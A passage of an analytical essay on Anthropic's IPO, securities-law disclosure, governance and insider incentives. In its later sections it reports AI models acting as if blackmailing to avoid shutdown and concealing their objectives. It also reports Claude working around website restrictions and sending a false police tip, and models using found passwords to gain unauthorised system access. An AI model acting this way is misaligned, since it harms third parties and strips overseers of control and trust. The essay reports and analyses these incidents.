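| 10 November | Second amendment, with a price range | $70 to $78 |
| 17 November | Third amendment | $70 to $78 |
| 18 November | Final offer price | $83 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
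| 19 November | First close | $97.17 |
| Week of 23 November | Lowest price | $73.85 |
| 30 November | First close above $100 | $106.45 |
| 4 December | Highest price | $124.17 |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the opening price, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the first close. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the late November prices. TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, a Chinese market report, gives the December high and says the shares quickly fell to about $114 that morning.

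The reported $81.3 billion is the 980 million shares sold multiplied by the $83 offer price. Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million shares but raised the number when it set the price (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the shares for about $2 billion, so the company raised $79.4 billion before fees. The $81.3 billion excludes the $26 billion private sale to business partners and the banks' option to buy another 147 million shares, which would bring in $12.2 billion more. At $83 a share, the $2 million minimum holding required to sue under Delaware's PBC law came to about 24,100 shares.

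### What securities law adds

Before the listing, outsiders had few ways to punish Anthropic for a misleading statement about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if the prospectus contained a false statement about something important to investors, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the document carefully, but the company can't.

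The law compensates investors only for money they lost. Damages under this rule are measured from no higher than the offer price of $83, so investors who still hold their shares can't claim anything while the shares trade above that price. When the shares touched $73.85, the buyers of all 980 million could have claimed at most about $9 billion, and only for the part of the fall caused by a false statement. If Anthropic had hidden a dangerous failure and its shares had kept rising, investors who still held them could not have claimed damages under this rule.

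Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering. Staff could sell some of their own shares from the first day, so people who bought on the exchange may find this hard to prove. Investors who sue over what Anthropic publishes after the listing generally have to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Anthropic must now file annual and quarterly reports, starting with the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027. Amodei and the finance chief must personally certify each report and certify that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. This could help with safety if it leads the company to track incidents more carefully.

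A listed company must disclose some events within four business days instead of waiting for its next report, such as a change to its charter or the departure of a director. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sends about it. This makes resignation a more powerful protest for the Trust's directors than it was before the listing.

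But the list of events doesn't include a failed safety test or the discovery that a model is dangerous. Nasdaq's rules call for prompt disclosure of news likely to affect the share price, which would include some safety failures but might not include one that mainly endangered people other than investors.

### Whether these duties make warnings clearer

Supporters of strict disclosure rules argue that the rules force companies to be candid. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this transparency was one of the great things about American capital markets. The rules are particularly strict about companies describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court covering San Francisco let investors pursue a case against Facebook for warning that others might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone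 already had.

Similar pressure may have helped change Anthropic's prospectus. In November the company added a statement that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though no current model had crossed it, according to Nolan.

The opposite worry is that lawyers turn plain warnings into a long list of things that "could" happen. Every extra warning protects the company a little more, so nobody has much reason to separate likely dangers from remote ones. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, which Mills compares with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Mowshowitz complained that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats problems with models' goals as ordinary engineering matters.

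The text supports him on the largest risks. Anthropic warned of catastrophe if people misused or weaponised AI, or if it was "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". The wording doesn't specify who would allow it, but it would sometimes be Anthropic, which sells agents designed to work for long periods with little supervision.

The prospectus lists the risk that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" and that this could hurt the company's business. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much blunter in September, when he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The two statements are compatible, but an investor who read only the prospectus would probably come away less worried than Amodei.

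The prospectus is far more specific about behavior Anthropic has already observed. The company disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic also told investors that its models do a growing share of its safety research, which a badly behaved model could undermine.

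Securities law seems fairly effective at getting companies to disclose incidents accurately, because a court can check whether they happened. It is much less effective for disclosures about the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody can prove that such an estimate was wrong. Companies are nearly always safest saying only that a catastrophe "could" happen.

### Mission and politics in the prospectus

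Anthropic's warning that it may act against investors' financial interests, even in the long term, is a case where cautious legal language helps safety. Someone who bought shares after reading it would struggle to argue that a costly delay had broken a promise. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety, it also gave up some of this protection. Directors would be better protected if the company had given buyers an example, such as that it might hold back its best model for six months.

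The company was more direct about politics, warning in the prospectus that its positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios' reading that the warning was about the Trump administration and that the company did not plan to change its behaviour. Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections, however the courts rule.

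This is fairly good evidence of intent, because Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon's terms when it wrote the warning. A company that wanted to reassure investors would rather have told them it was repairing relations. Democrats in Congress may soon add to the pressure. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, reports that they will control both chambers in 2027, and that Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren had written to warn Amodei that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

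### Risks to people who own no shares

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, criticizes the prospectus for treating harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic. Even the company's openness is listed as a risk, because its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills because of it.

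He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. It would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam, so he is partly recommending his own work. Some of his examples have little to do with Anthropic, such as a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content for another company's AI.

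It is a little unfair to criticise Anthropic for writing its prospectus for investors, since that is the purpose of a prospectus, and Anthropic already has a public benefit report in which to discuss harm to other people. Chakravorti's better point is that Anthropic's disclosures in that report describe effort rather than results, so the public can't learn from a list of safety projects how often Claude has hurt someone.

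The risks to investors and the risks to the public differ most in a catastrophe. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, so victims would bear any damage beyond what Anthropic and its insurers could pay for. That part of the loss falls outside the prospectus, which describes risks to investors. Anthropic could fill this gap by using its public benefit report to publish its own estimate of how likely such an accident is.

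### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, is a useful test of what these legal duties would change. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

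In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam and seems to have done no damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

If Anthropic had been a listed company in July, securities law probably wouldn't have made it disclose the tip any sooner. The incident cost shareholders nothing, so the company could reasonably have decided they didn't need to know. Disclosure rules also don't help until a company notices a problem, and part of the delay came from detecting this one. The police needed a rule requiring developers to tell the people affected, which is different from a duty to tell investors.

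The sale of shares may still have encouraged openness. Anthropic published the report 17 days before its prospectus, in which it warned that AI systems might take harmful actions without human intervention. It would have been risky to describe this as only a possibility while keeping known cases private. The timing doesn't prove that lawyers prompted the report, since Anthropic had often published embarrassing findings about its models before.

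In a more serious example from the prospectus, four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Mills. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That is only partly reassuring, because it means a model can break into a real system just by trying hard to finish its task.

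### What founders and staff stand to gain

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares can't outvote the founders, but founders and staff own a lot of the stock and may come to share investors' concerns. The personal finance guide *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the existing shareholders who sold in the offering were the seven co-founders. If so, they received about $280 million each on average, but sold only about 1.4% of their holdings.

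In January 2026, Amodei made public the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. At the first day's closing price, each founder's remaining shares were worth about $23 billion, of which they would keep about $4.7 billion under the pledge. A $10 rise in the share price would add about $480 million to what each founder keeps, compared with $2.4 billion without the pledge. The pledge therefore greatly weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it. Someone with $4.7 billion also has little use for another $480 million, so I expect reputation and the wish to stay at the frontier to influence the founders more than their own wealth does.

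Ordinary employees may feel the share price more. Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, reports that they could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day. An employee whose unsold shares were worth $5 million at the first close had about $3.8 million at the following week's low. Someone planning to buy a house with that money would have good reason to dread an announcement that lowered the share price.

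This pressure is probably strongest in the first months. Moadel (2026) notes in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* that more insider sales and the end of selling restrictions are still to come. Until the restrictions end, staff can't easily protect themselves from a fall in the share price. Once they have sold enough to feel secure, they can support a costly delay or resign in protest at less financial risk. Insider trading law also bars an employee who knows about an unannounced safety problem from selling before investors hear of it.

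*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a staff divided among true believers, effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the IPO. It also describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Employees other than the co-founders vote on whether to overrule the Trust, so if the company increasingly hires people attracted by its shares, those votes will protect the Trust less well.

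### Who controls the public benefit fund

The fund that Anthropic announced in October also gains if the company succeeds. Its 846.8 million shares were worth about $82 billion at the first day's closing price. The shares carry no votes, so whoever manages the fund can't use them to elect directors or defend the Trust. Anthropic's board decides whether the fund gets more shares.

That gives the company influence over the fund, which has almost no influence in return. Control over grants matters too, because $82 billion could support a large part of the world's AI safety research. Researchers hoping for a grant might hesitate to criticise Anthropic if its executives had a say in the decision. Independent grant-makers with fixed terms would reduce this problem, and a rule for selling the shares gradually would make the fund less dependent on Anthropic's share price.

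### How investors valued the governance structure

Investors bought 155 million more shares than Anthropic had first planned to offer, and paid more than the top of its price range, even though the prospectus disclosed that public shareholders would never control the company. The structure didn't deter enough buyers to make raising money difficult, so a future board would find it hard to argue that Anthropic must abandon the Trust to attract capital.

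Business partners paid $83 each for non-voting shares, the same price the public paid for voting shares. This suggests that the vote was worth very little to the partners, which makes sense when the founders can outvote everyone else. But the comparison is imperfect because the partners have other ways to influence Anthropic, and their shares become voting shares when sold to an outsider.

It is harder to tell whether investors would have paid more for an ordinary company. The shares fell in their first week while other AI stocks surged, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, pointed to governance and the supply of shares as possible reasons. But the price rose 68% from its low to its high within two weeks while the governance structure stayed the same, so other things clearly moved the price much more. The offering also covered only about 5% of the company's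 shares, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price.

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December, according to TMTPost. Funds that track the index must buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company's structure, including the Trust.

Strong demand and the $83 price also fit two opposite explanations. Investors may believe Anthropic's claim that caution is good for business in the long run. Or they may have paid a high price because they don't take the safety commitments seriously and expect the founders and trustees never to give up much profit.

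We can learn even less about catastrophic risk from the share price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes how hard it is for investors to weigh the promise of the technology against its dangers. But they have no financial reason to consider the risk of human extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone gains nothing by buying bonds instead, because bonds would be just as worthless if everyone died. The share price could therefore be high even if investors believe that Anthropic's products are extremely dangerous.

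Outsiders would learn much more from the first announcement of a long and expensive safety delay. They could compare the share price just before and just after it to estimate how much investors had expected Anthropic to put its mission first. The smaller the fall, the more likely it would be that investors had already allowed for such decisions.
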